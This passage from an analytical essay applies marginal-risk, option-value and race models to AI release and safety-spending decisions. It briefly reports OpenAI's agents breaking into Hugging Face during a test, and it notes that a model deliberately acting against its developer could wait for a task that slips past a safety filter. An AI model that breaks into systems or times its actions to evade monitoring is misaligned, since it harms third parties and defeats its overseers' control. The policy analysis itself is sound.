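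If sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 and fall in Richard's usual range about 95 percent of the time, the "essentially zero" effect of one purchase is about 0.00000006 extra shirts. The figure is this small because a bell curve makes sales far from the average extremely unlikely. If the shirts become a craze in one month out of a hundred, and sales could then be anywhere from 10,000 to 30,000, the expected effect rises to 0.0025 shirts. That is some 40,000 times as large, but still far below one. When the threshold is far away, the estimate depends mostly on how the developer models rare events, for which it has the least data.

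Budolfson thinks real supply chains resemble Richard's business. Shops and wholesalers absorb small changes in demand, for example by selling old meat to a dog food plant. Even if a purchase increased the price of cattle by a cent, many ranchers would still raise as many animals as they could afford. He argues that the distance to the tipping point generally matters much more than the number of people involved.

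Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them. The chance of reaching one falls, but the effect of reaching it should rise to compensate. Ranchers may ignore a small price change this year, but lower profits leave them less to invest next year and may push a few out of the business. Most importantly, real shoppers don't have the information Budolfson gives Richard's customers. They know buffers exist, but they don't know where the thresholds are or how close demand is to them, and Hedden doubts that industry experts know either. The expected effect also doesn't have to be a full chicken. If a bird's suffering outweighs the pleasure of 100 chicken meals, an expected effect of a hundredth of a bird is enough.

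Hedden concedes that no argument from first principles can settle the matter, because it depends on each person's evidence. Voters, for example, have polls, so they often know that they are far from the threshold. He also notes that the objection could hold even for someone who doesn't know the details, if whoever set up the system had kept the threshold well away from ordinary demand. He sees little reason to expect this in farming, where no one producer controls the market. Engineers, however, deliberately leave such a gap, called a safety margin.

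The philosopher Alastair Norcross goes further than Hedden, arguing that the objections to these calculations fail and that even quite different figures would justify avoiding meat. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) offers another reply: if buffers are large enough to excuse one shopper, they may also excuse the whole group of people who are willing to change. In the example with a threshold between 7 and 9, the buffer excuses a group that can manage seven units but not one that can manage nine.

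Hedden seems right about chickens, but a developer's situation may fit either Hedden's argument or Budolfson's. A developer whose servers a student could break into knows that one more lock won't stop a foreign intelligence service. For that developer, Budolfson's objection is correct about the next unit but doesn't count against the whole measure, because the developer can buy all nine units, whereas a shopper controls only one purchase.

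### One developer among three

Deciding whether to build a dangerous system at all is closer to the shopper's problem, because the outcome depends on what other developers do. Suppose each of three developers independently has an 80 percent chance of building a very powerful system, and the first one built has a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If it doesn't cause one, it prevents any later system from causing one.

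| Developers | Chance that at least one builds it | Risk of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The figures are the same if the systems share so much technology that either all of them would be safe or none would. If each system were a separate danger, the total would be 97.8 percent and the third developer would add 5.6 points.

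Each developer can therefore defend itself by pointing out that its marginal risk is only 2.88 points, which is correct given what the other two are doing. But the three marginal risks add up to only 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total, so counting this way leaves most of the risk unattributed to any developer.

Decisions to stop are complementary measures, like the hold and the locks in the last section. The first developer to stop removes 2.88 points of risk, the second removes 14.4 and the third removes 72. Suppose going ahead brings each developer a benefit worth 5 points of risk. Each compares that benefit with the 2.88 points it would remove by stopping first, and goes ahead. Together they gain 15 points and cause 89.28 points of risk, so their combined choices fail the total test even though each developer applied it correctly to its own choice.

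When the developers' risks are independent, the defence works only if the others are already very likely to cause a catastrophe. If each of three developers has a 1 percent chance of causing one, the total risk is 2.97 percent, and the third developer adds 0.98 percentage points, almost all of its own 1 percent. Its contribution is small in the first example because the other two make a catastrophe nearly certain without it. The defence is stronger when the risk is shared. If there is a 1 percent chance that the common technology is unsafe and the other two are certain to build it, the third adds nothing to the risk.

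A stronger version of the defence is that a careful developer lowers the total risk by taking part. Suppose the third developer's system would be catastrophic only half the time, and all those who build one are equally likely to be first. Adding this developer to the other two cuts the risk from 86.4 to about 76 percent. Any failure rate below about 81 percent would lower the risk, so the newcomer only has to be somewhat safer than its rivals. But all three developers can believe they are safer than the others, and they can't all be right. The calculation also leaves out any effect on the race. If a third developer as risky as the other two makes everyone hurry, and the chance of catastrophe from the first system rises from 90 to 92 percent, that developer adds 4.9 percentage points to the total risk instead of 2.88.

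Coordination is better than asking one developer to stop alone. Unlike millions of shoppers, three companies might be able to negotiate with one another. A developer could offer to stop if both of the others do. It loses nothing if they refuse, and if they accept, it gives up 5 to help remove 89.28. This works only if each can check that the others are keeping their word. A marginal-risk calculation that treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed leaves out this option.

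### Marginal risk as a measure

Marginal risk is still a reasonable measure, because judging any action means comparing the world with it to the world without it, as Dupuit did with his canal. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies this comparison to open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. It defines marginal risk as the extra risk of misuse beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already allow. For example, the marginal risk of a model that can describe a dangerous pathogen depends on how much the model adds to what a library or search engine provides.

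Kapoor and colleagues' method starts by identifying a specific threat, along with the existing risk and defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the remaining assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. In their own two worked examples, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, where defenders could use the same tools, and considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open models had made much easier to produce. The first judgment was about the models of early 2024, and it would be a mistake to apply it to those of 2026.

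Kapoor and colleagues don't offer this as a complete rule for releases. It can't weigh the added risk against the benefits of releasing a model, it covers only risks that people have thought of, and it can show that coordination is needed but doesn't bring it about. Marginal risk is therefore only one side of the total cost-benefit test, and it often isn't measured. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

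The result also depends heavily on the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several in use, including human performance, the models available at some past date, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's current one. They accept marginal risk in general, partly because the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is hard to estimate, but they worry about using a competitor's current model as the baseline. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a rival had killed more passengers. They find occasional precedent in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a virus that many already study may seem to add little risk, but those laboratories work under strict outside supervision.

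### Which developers' policies use it

By October 2025, thirteen AI developers had published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that different dangerous capabilities require. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors.

OpenAI has the most explicit clause. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists four conditions. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025)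 reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. OpenAI says in a later document on its legal obligations that the framework is still the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, the first version committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It allowed an exception because of rivals only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then also press for US regulation. Version 3.0 replaced this policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*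 (2026), in effect since July 8, has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these are meant to cover models that are risky in absolute terms even if they add little to the risk from others.

The other four were less direct when Williams and colleagues examined them. Google DeepMind had removed a line that made its safeguards depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it could still lower security for a model if public models with weaker security were at least as capable. Meta set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Microsoft and Amazon measured what a model adds to tools that are already available, which may include other companies' models.

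### How the competitor baseline can raise total risk

The reasoning behind such clauses is that if an equally capable model is available without safeguards, a malicious user will choose that one, so strict safeguards on a second model cost money without protecting anybody. To rely on this, a developer has to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can establish all three. Anthropic was still unsure whether its Claude Opus 4 model had crossed the relevant threshold when it released the model under stricter safeguards. It had full access to that model, and it would know far less about a competitor's.

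Even perfect information would not be enough for some harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice to a fixed share of its users, a second chatbot that does the same harms another group of people. Two models with different strengths can also do more damage together than either could alone.

The baseline also moves with each release. Suppose a release may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk from models already on the market. If six developers each release two models a year, total risk can rise by 1.2 points a year even though every release passes. A fixed baseline prevents this, because releases fail once earlier ones have used up the 0.1 points. Williams and colleagues describe both this gradual rise and a sudden one, in which one careless developer triggers all the others' competitor clauses at once.

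If a model was safe before a dozen relaxations of its safeguards and is dangerous after them, the relaxations can't all have been harmless, even if each seemed too small to matter and no test detected a change at any single step. Kagan discusses a similar case, a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which supposedly raises the current too little for the victim to notice. If the victim reports no pain at the start and agony at the end, he argues, the report must change at some switch, so at least one switch makes a perceptible difference. Hedden adds that one state can be slightly worse than another even if the victim can't tell them apart.

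### Safety work that companies would have paid for anyway

Counting only the difference one actor makes can reduce the estimated benefit of good actions as well as the estimated harm of bad ones. A 2026 argument applies this to people who fund or carry out AI safety research. Companies have commercial reasons to pay for some safety work, since accidents bring lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity. In the simplest version of the argument, a company spends on safety until another dollar there earns as much as another dollar spent on capability. If a charity then pays for safety work that the company was about to buy, the company spends its own money on something else.

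Suppose a company would spend 10 units on safety, but cuts its spending to 7 when a charity funds 3 units of the same kind of work. The total is still 10. Small projects close to what companies already do would then achieve almost nothing, and might free some money for capability research. Ambitious projects avoid this problem if no company would have funded them, as with long-shot alignment research or methods for checking compliance with an international treaty. Size alone doesn't prevent displacement, because a large project of the ordinary kind would still replace the company's own 10 units.

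Complete displacement is an extreme assumption, and the argument includes no estimate of the real rate. Some researchers will also do the work better than the people a company would otherwise have hired. But partial displacement can still change a decision. Suppose a project costs 1 and would produce a benefit of 4 if the company cut none of its own work. If the company instead cuts 80 cents of equivalent work for each dollar's worth that outsiders supply, the project adds only 0.8, which is less than it costs.

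Outside funding can lead a company to spend more of its own money on safety when a measure can't be adopted in part. Suppose a new training method costs 12 to develop and is worth 8 to the company, so the company doesn't develop it. If a charity pays 5, the company will pay the other 7, and 5 of outside money will have produced 12 of safety work. If the method were worth 15 to the company, the company would have paid the full cost anyway, and the charity's 5 would only save it money. Outside funding does the most for discrete measures that a company is close to adopting, so a funder needs to know how far the cost exceeds the measure's value to the company.

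A second part of the argument is about warning signs. Companies became more willing to spend on safety after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. If visible accidents drive safety effort, then preventing small accidents also reduces the effort that would have followed them. Taken literally, this supports leaving some early problems alone, which is a risky conclusion to draw from a simplified model. The response to an accident can be late or badly chosen, other people bear the harm in the meantime, and the first serious accident may not be small enough to learn from.

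## Waiting for evidence when a release cannot be undone

The total test compares a measure with going without it as if the developer had to decide today, but a developer can usually postpone a release. If it holds a model back this spring, it can still release it in the autumn, whereas it often can't undo a release. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. Even if customers reach the model only through the company's servers, switching it off doesn't repair the harm it has already done. When a release is final and waiting brings information, a positive net benefit today isn't enough to justify going ahead.

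### A release that passes the total test and should still wait

Suppose that releasing a model now gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 30 with probability 0.2. The expected net benefit is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

so the release passes the total test. Waiting six months cuts the gain to 9, because customers go without the model in the meantime. If the developer will know by then whether the model is safe, it will release only a safe one, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. If it will learn nothing, it faces the same gamble later for a smaller prize:

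0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 30 = 1.2

In that case it should release now.

With full learning, waiting is better than releasing now whenever the chance of a bad model is above about 3 percent. But releasing now still has a positive net benefit until that chance reaches 25 percent. Between those two thresholds, a developer that relies only on the total test will release too early.

The option value of waiting is the gain from keeping an irreversible choice open until the developer knows more. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. It adds that costs can be irreversible as well as benefits, as when a firm buys equipment that has only one use, so the argument doesn't always favour caution. A developer that is unsure whether an expensive change of architecture will make its models safer may have good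 reason to wait for a cheaper experiment before paying for the change.

### The theory behind the example

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the basic argument in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. Their concern was the irreversible development of natural land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it with two periods and an owner who either develops a piece of land (1) or preserves it (0). B₁ is the benefit in the first period and B₂ the benefit in the second, which depends on something unknown, θ, that the owner learns at the start of the second period. Developing now is worth

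B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

where E stands for the expected value. Preserving is worth

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

because the owner will see θ before choosing again. An analyst who replaces the uncertain future with its average gets a different value for preserving:

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

Fisher says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made this substitution. It can undervalue preserving the land but never overvalue it, because choosing well in each case is at least as good as making one choice for the average case. In the release example, the error is 7.2 − 1.2 = 6. The error doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since all the benefits are simple expected values.

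Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a parallel argument about business investment in 1994. A firm can build a factory now or wait a year to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. Waiting may be better even if the factory is worth more than it costs. Dixit and Pindyck compare the opportunity to invest to a call option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price.

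Fisher argues that the two theories are formally equivalent, but his proof works only if the owner would wait even without learning. In the release example, a developer that expected to learn nothing would release now and get 2. Waiting with full learning is therefore worth 6 more than waiting without learning, but only 5.2 more than releasing now. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains this difference. The 1974 concept measures the value of learning given that the owner preserves the land, while Dixit and Pindyck's concept measures the net value of preserving it when the owner will learn. A developer deciding whether to hold a release needs the second figure. The first measures how much a test is worth to a developer that has already decided to hold.

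Ben Bernanke had reached a simple form of the rule much earlier. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), he argued that a firm should invest only when deferring a project would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the release example, deferring costs 0.8 and the information is worth up to 6.

All-or-nothing choices make marginal reasoning difficult, but they simplify the question of whether to wait for evidence. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the 1974 results hold for such choices and for benefits that rise in a straight line. If the investment is divisible and its benefits follow a curve, the prospect of learning can make the first investment larger or smaller. For example, a firm might buy machinery before it knows the price of its product and hire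 workers afterwards. Whether the prospect of learning the price makes it buy less machinery depends on how easily workers can replace machines. Hanemann (1989) had also found, in *Information and the concept of option value*, that some of the conclusions change when there is a continuum of choices. Earlier economists thought the exceptions were common, whereas Narain and colleagues think the real ones are rare in practice. This disagreement doesn't affect a developer facing a yes-or-no release, because the 1974 results hold for all-or-nothing choices.

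### What has to happen during the delay

Most tests fall somewhere between full learning and none. If a test catches a share q of bad models and never stops a good one, waiting is worth

7.2 − 6(1 − q) = 1.2 + 6q

This is more than 2 if q is above about 13 percent. That threshold is low because the possible loss is three times the gain and the delay does little harm. False alarms raise the threshold. If the test also stops one good model in ten, it has to catch about 25 percent of the bad ones, and if it stops one in three, about 53 percent.

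The result also has to be able to change the decision. If a developer will release the model whatever the test finds, q is zero, however good the test is. It is also zero if the safety staff work on something else during the hold. Only problems that the developer's usual tests would have missed count toward q.

Repairing a bad model is worth more than detecting it, because detection saves only the 30 the developer would have lost, while a repair also earns the 9. If engineers can repair more than about 10 percent of bad models during the delay, waiting is better than releasing now, even if they never find out which models they repaired. If they can repair every one, waiting is worth the full 9.

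The same reasoning shows when to stop waiting. Suppose each six-month round of testing catches half of the remaining bad models and takes another 1 off the gain. The developer should hold the model for one round. If it passes, the chance that it is bad has fallen from 20 to about 11 percent. Releasing it then is worth 4.7, while another round followed by release is worth 5.4, so it should hold again. After the second pass the chance is about 6 percent, and a third round is worth slightly less than releasing. The release itself is indivisible, but time isn't, so the developer can compare one more round with its cost. (Looking one round ahead fails if the useful evidence arrives only after several rounds.)

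Gan models a longer delay of this kind in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). A lab stops advancing its models for 12 months, puts its spare computing power into safety research, and then follows its original development path exactly a year late. Because it has more computing power by then, it needs a smaller share for development. If computing power doubles every six months and the original path would have taken half of it, the delayed path takes an eighth. The lab can therefore continue a large safety programme after the pause. In the model's units, the lab builds 1.96 of safety knowledge during the pause and another 2.78 while it catches up. If it instead returned all its computing power to capability research after the pause, it would lose much of that second gain. These figures come from a scenario built on judgments about risk, and nobody has measured how much safety a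 year of research produces.

### Jones on when to stop

Before he modelled safety spending, Jones asked how far to take the development of AI at all. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a choice of T, the number of years to let AI run. Each year raises consumption at a rate g and brings a probability δ of human extinction, so consumption per person grows to c₀e^(gT) and the chance of survival falls to e^(−δT). Nobody learns anything along the way. The best T is the one at which

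v(c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States it is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. With growth of 10 percent a year and a 1 percent yearly risk, the right side is 10. Society should therefore run the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year.

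How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. At γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), v rises very slowly with income, so consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, v rises linearly, so consumption only has to grow by 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction. At γ = 3, it takes 2.4 years, with a 2 percent chance. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the right side of the equation is 5 and life is already too valuable to gamble, so the best T is zero for all three values of γ.

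Jones says he made up the two risk figures. He stresses how much the answers differ at 1 and 2 percent, but the best T falls smoothly between them. With logarithmic utility, it is 40 years at a risk of 1 percent, just under 7 years at 1.5 percent, and zero from about 1.7 percent upward. This is ordinary marginal reasoning about how many years to use AI.

His second model has a discrete choice. Society either adopts AI, with a one-time risk of extinction, or never does. The table shows the highest risk worth taking:

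| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2 or 3, there is a ceiling on how good consumption can make a person's life, so even infinite consumption justifies only a little more risk than 10 percent growth does. Better health matters far more because it adds years of life, which extinction would take away. For γ = 2, the future without AI is worth 325 in the formula's units. Growth of 10 percent raises that to 342, and also halving the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, raises it to 458. Gambling on the future worth 458 is better than going without AI as long as the chance of extinction is below 29 percent.

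People who give more weight to future generations don't necessarily accept less risk in this model. When Jones lowers the rate at which he discounts the future, with infinite consumption and γ = 2, the cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent without health gains but rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent with them, because future people would live longer too. It matters at least as much that Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of people. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and for them all the cutoffs are too high.

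### Never, or a year later

The cutoffs in the table are for a society that must choose between now and never. Jones mentions in his conclusion that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further before applying calculations like his. Adding that option to his formula changes the results enormously.

Suppose γ = 2, AI brings 10 percent growth and halves mortality, and the risk is 20 percent, below the cutoff of 29 percent. Adoption easily passes the total test, with a value of 366 against 325 for never adopting. But waiting a year to adopt is better still if it reduces the risk to 19.7 percent or lower. Although the delay means less growth and more deaths, this loss is smaller than a quarter of a percentage point of the value of the whole future.

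Waiting has less of an advantage when the risk is already low. If the risk starts at 1 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk to about 0.4 percent or less. So the same benefits can justify delaying a dangerous technology for a tiny proportional reduction in its risk, but adopting a fairly safe one immediately. Someone who uses Jones's cutoffs to argue for immediate adoption needs to show that nobody could reduce the risk by even a small amount in a year.

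### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Two other models lead to opposite conclusions about delay, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about where the evidence comes from. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that chooses how fast the many sectors of its economy adopt a new technology and learns about the dangers over time. The best adoption path is gradual and typically convex, meaning it starts slowly and speeds up.

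A simple calculation shows how such a path can arise. Suppose a technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and that if it is, the danger has a 50 percent chance of becoming apparent each year. If no danger appears, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to 11 percent after one year, 6 percent after two and 3 percent after three. A sector that would gain 10 from a safe technology passes the total test at the start only if its possible loss is below 40. That limit rises to 80 after one year without signs of danger, 160 after two and 320 after three. If the sectors' possible losses are spread evenly over a wide range, the number ready to adopt doubles every year, so the economy as a whole adopts gradually even though each sector makes a yes-or-no decision.

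Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when a technology improves faster, it may be better to adopt it more slowly. This happens if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, so that a more useful system is also more destructive when it goes wrong. A developer therefore can't assume that a bigger benefit strengthens the case for an early release.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that regulators learn about harms from the real-world use of AI. This generally favours faster adoption, which brings the benefits earlier and reveals the harms sooner. Economic Policy's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives the examples of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers, all of which are hard to assess in a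 laboratory.

Gans's argument fits the release example if q is close to zero for tests before release. Waiting is then worth little more than 1.2, and releasing is worth 2. The case for release is even stronger if the developer would notice a bad model quickly and withdraw it, so that the loss is L instead of 30. If L is below 4, releasing now is worth more than 7.2, so it is better than waiting for a perfect test. A loss that small is plausible for a tool that makes students lazier, but not for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, where the first evidence from real use might be the full loss. The two models apply to different kinds of harm, and a single release can involve both.

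### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow both kinds of learning. A company chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and can never scale it back. Scaling up and waiting both reveal information, but scaling up risks irreversible harm and waiting delays the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants, but does know that the company takes more risk than society would like, either because other people bear part of the harm or because the company gets an unusually large share of the gains.

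In the release example, suppose the company bears only 5 of the 30 in losses from a bad model. With a test that catches half of bad models, waiting is worth 4.2 to society and releasing now is worth 2. For the company, waiting is worth 6.7 and releasing now is worth 7, so it releases now.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of the technology that the regulator raises as evidence arrives. The company pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. They prove that this rule gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however large its bias toward risk. If the company stays below the cap, that suggests it has private doubts or hopes to learn more. Because the company is less cautious than society, those reasons matter at least as much to society, so the regulator needs to restrain the company only when it wants to exceed the cap.

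Their second theorem is that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both offers the same guarantee and would never give the regulator reason to abandon it later. Under another policy, the company might speed up or slow down just to influence the next rule. The results also hold if time allows people to reduce the danger as well as study it, provided that this is no easier at a larger scale.

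The model covers discrete measures as well as gradual ones. If the only levels are "unreleased" and "released", the speed limit becomes an earliest release date that moves as evidence comes in. But the theorems provide no numbers, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be. To set one, the regulator has to work out what it would do if it ran the company itself with only the evidence it has, which requires the same uncertain estimates of harm and learning. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and had taught people a great deal.

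### When waiting has its own dangers

In all these calculations except Jones's version with health gains, the only harm from waiting is a postponed benefit, but waiting can also be dangerous in itself. Gan divides the danger of developing AI into step risk, which comes with each increase in capability, however slowly it happens, and state risk, which builds up each month that a model of a given capability is in use. Slowing down leaves step risk unchanged and increases state risk, so a delay has to produce enough safety knowledge to make up for the additional months.

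Gan also refers to a 2026 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom as work that compares the safety gained by waiting with the hazard of waiting. The basic comparison fits in one line if we count only survival. Let r be the risk from launching a system today, k the rate at which safety work reduces r, and m the yearly risk of a catastrophe while we wait. Another year of waiting helps as long as

kr > m(1 − r)

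Waiting another year is worthwhile if the safety work done in that year removes more risk than the wait adds. Suppose the risk from release, r, is 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If waiting carries a risk of 1 percent a year, the best delay is about eight years, by which time r has fallen to 9 percent. If that risk is 2.5 percent a year or more, it is best not to wait.

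This model has a single launch, but the best launch date changes smoothly with the assumptions. The date depends heavily on what m includes, which can be wars and pandemics that a safe system might have prevented. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might add the deaths from disease that the system would have prevented, although this relies on Jones's assumption that individual deaths and extinction are interchangeable. Anyone who thinks extinction is far worse than the sum of individual deaths would leave out the disease deaths and wait longer.

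### A rival who may not wait

Another danger of waiting is that a rival may release first. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. The winner takes everything, and a catastrophe ruins both. In ordinary races, a large possible loss is a reason to hold back, and enough uncertainty can lead both rivals to wait. In Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision, because a player whose rival is going to deploy anyway faces the same catastrophe whether it deploys or waits.

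In the release example, suppose a rival will certainly release an equally risky model if the developer waits. Waiting is then worth −6, because the developer shares the loss and gets none of the gain. Releasing is worth 2, so the developer releases. If the loss is 300 instead of 30, releasing is worth −52 and waiting −60. The developer still releases, because the expected loss is the same either way and cancels out of the comparison. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

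But the cancellation is complete only if the rival is certain to go ahead. With a perfect test and a possible loss of 30, the developer should wait if the chance that the rival releases first is below about 39 percent. With a possible loss of 300, it should wait if that chance is below about 88 percent. So a worse catastrophe strengthens the case for waiting when the rival might wait too. Tan contrasts his result with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who study players deciding whether to start racing at all. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

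Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because the prize for winning stays the same. Companies became more willing to spend on safety after the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that warnings have some effect, though companies can spend more on safety without delaying a release.

His two remedies change the payoffs. One is to make whoever deploys liable for the harm. In a two-player race, this liability has to equal twice each player's loss, because the catastrophe hits both. A court would probably be unable to collect it after an extinction, so it has to deter players beforehand. The other is to share the prize. If the developer in the release example still received 5 when a rival safely released first, it should wait with a perfect test as long as the chance of that release was below about 57 percent, instead of 39. With a test that catches only half of bad models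 and no sharing, the limit is about 22 percent. A developer can therefore defend an early release by pointing to its competitors only if it has some estimate of how likely they are to go first and how much it would have learned by waiting.

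## Applying a measure in part, by time, users, tasks or compute

In the release example, the developer either kept the model from everyone or gave it to everyone on the same day. It could also start with a few of its customers. That helps most when only real use shows whether a model is harmful, the situation in which Gans favoured early adoption. A good model gains 10, a bad one loses 30, and there is a 20 percent chance that the model is bad. If tests before release reveal nothing, waiting six months is worth 1.2 and releasing now is worth 2. Suppose the developer instead gives the model to 5 percent of its customers, six months of use show whether it is bad, and the harm is proportional to the number of users. This is worth

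0.8 × 9.05 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 6.94

which is almost as good as waiting for a perfect test.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) also assumes proportional harm in its model of staged releases, and concludes that the first stage should be partial. The assumption suits a chatbot that gives bad health advice, but not a model that could help one user build a weapon. If anyone among the first 5 percent of users could cause the whole loss of 30, the staged release is worth only 1.24, less than releasing to everyone at once. A developer can divide almost any measure by users, time, tasks or computing power, but it is harder to determine whether the benefit divides along with it.

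### Expensive safety for a few tasks

People often object to safety measures that use a lot of computing power because a company that pays a large alignment tax will lose customers to one that doesn't. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, replies that this assumes the company pays the tax on every task. If a very safe system costs m times as much to run as an ordinary one and does a share p of the work, total running costs rise by

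p(m − 1)

Making 1 percent of tasks ten times as expensive therefore adds 9 percent to the total cost. In Gooen's example, making 0.1 percent of tasks a hundred times as expensive adds just under 10 percent. If nearly all the catastrophic risk lies in fewer than 1 percent of tasks, as he suspects, a company could get most of the benefit of a very expensive measure at a price it can afford.

The extra money could pay for more checks while the model works, some of which Redwood Research has studied. It could also pay for a different model that its developers have vetted more thoroughly or trained to be easier to inspect. A company could then adopt a new architecture or training method for only part of its work. But using the model for fewer tasks reduces only the running cost. Suppose ordinary running costs are 100 and the safe model costs 40 to build. Using it for 1 percent of tasks at ten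 times the price adds 9 in running costs and 40 in building costs, or 49 in total. The 40 is a fixed cost, so it needs the total test. Gooen expects a market in highly reliable agents, which would spread the 40 over many buyers.

The proposal's weak point is that somebody has to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance. Suppose 1 percent of tasks are dangerous, and a filter catches 80 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. The expensive system then does 5.75 percent of the work, and costs rise by 52 percent instead of the 9 percent expected with a perfect filter, mostly because of false alarms. A fifth of the dangerous tasks still go to the ordinary system. If a model might deliberately act against its developer, these missed tasks could matter more than their number suggests, because the model could wait for one before acting.

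Gooen suggests two ways to find the right tasks. One is to get better at judging which tasks are critical, starting with obvious ones such as developing and deploying frontier models or moving a large company's database. The other is to organise work so that critical steps go through a narrow channel. Companies already do this with bank accounts, which only a few trusted employees can use while everyone else sends requests. The second approach looks more robust because it relies less on predicting which tasks are critical. An agent without access to the account can't empty it, even if the filter classified its task as harmless.

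Prices could partly determine which tasks get a safety measure. Gooen expects that if companies charged a hundred times as much for more robust agents, customers would use them for some of their most important work. That seems right when the customer would bear the loss, such as damage to its own database, but pricing wouldn't help much when the loss would fall on other people.

A commenter on *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* asked what the "top" tasks were the top of, and noted that developers already run safety classifiers on every prompt. The reply was that those classifiers mainly refuse openly hazardous requests, such as how to make a bomb, whereas the proposal is about robustness in ordinary but important work. Gooen concedes that concentration would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks. The proposal therefore depends on how risk is distributed, and although he doesn't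 expect it to be widely spread, he has no data on this.

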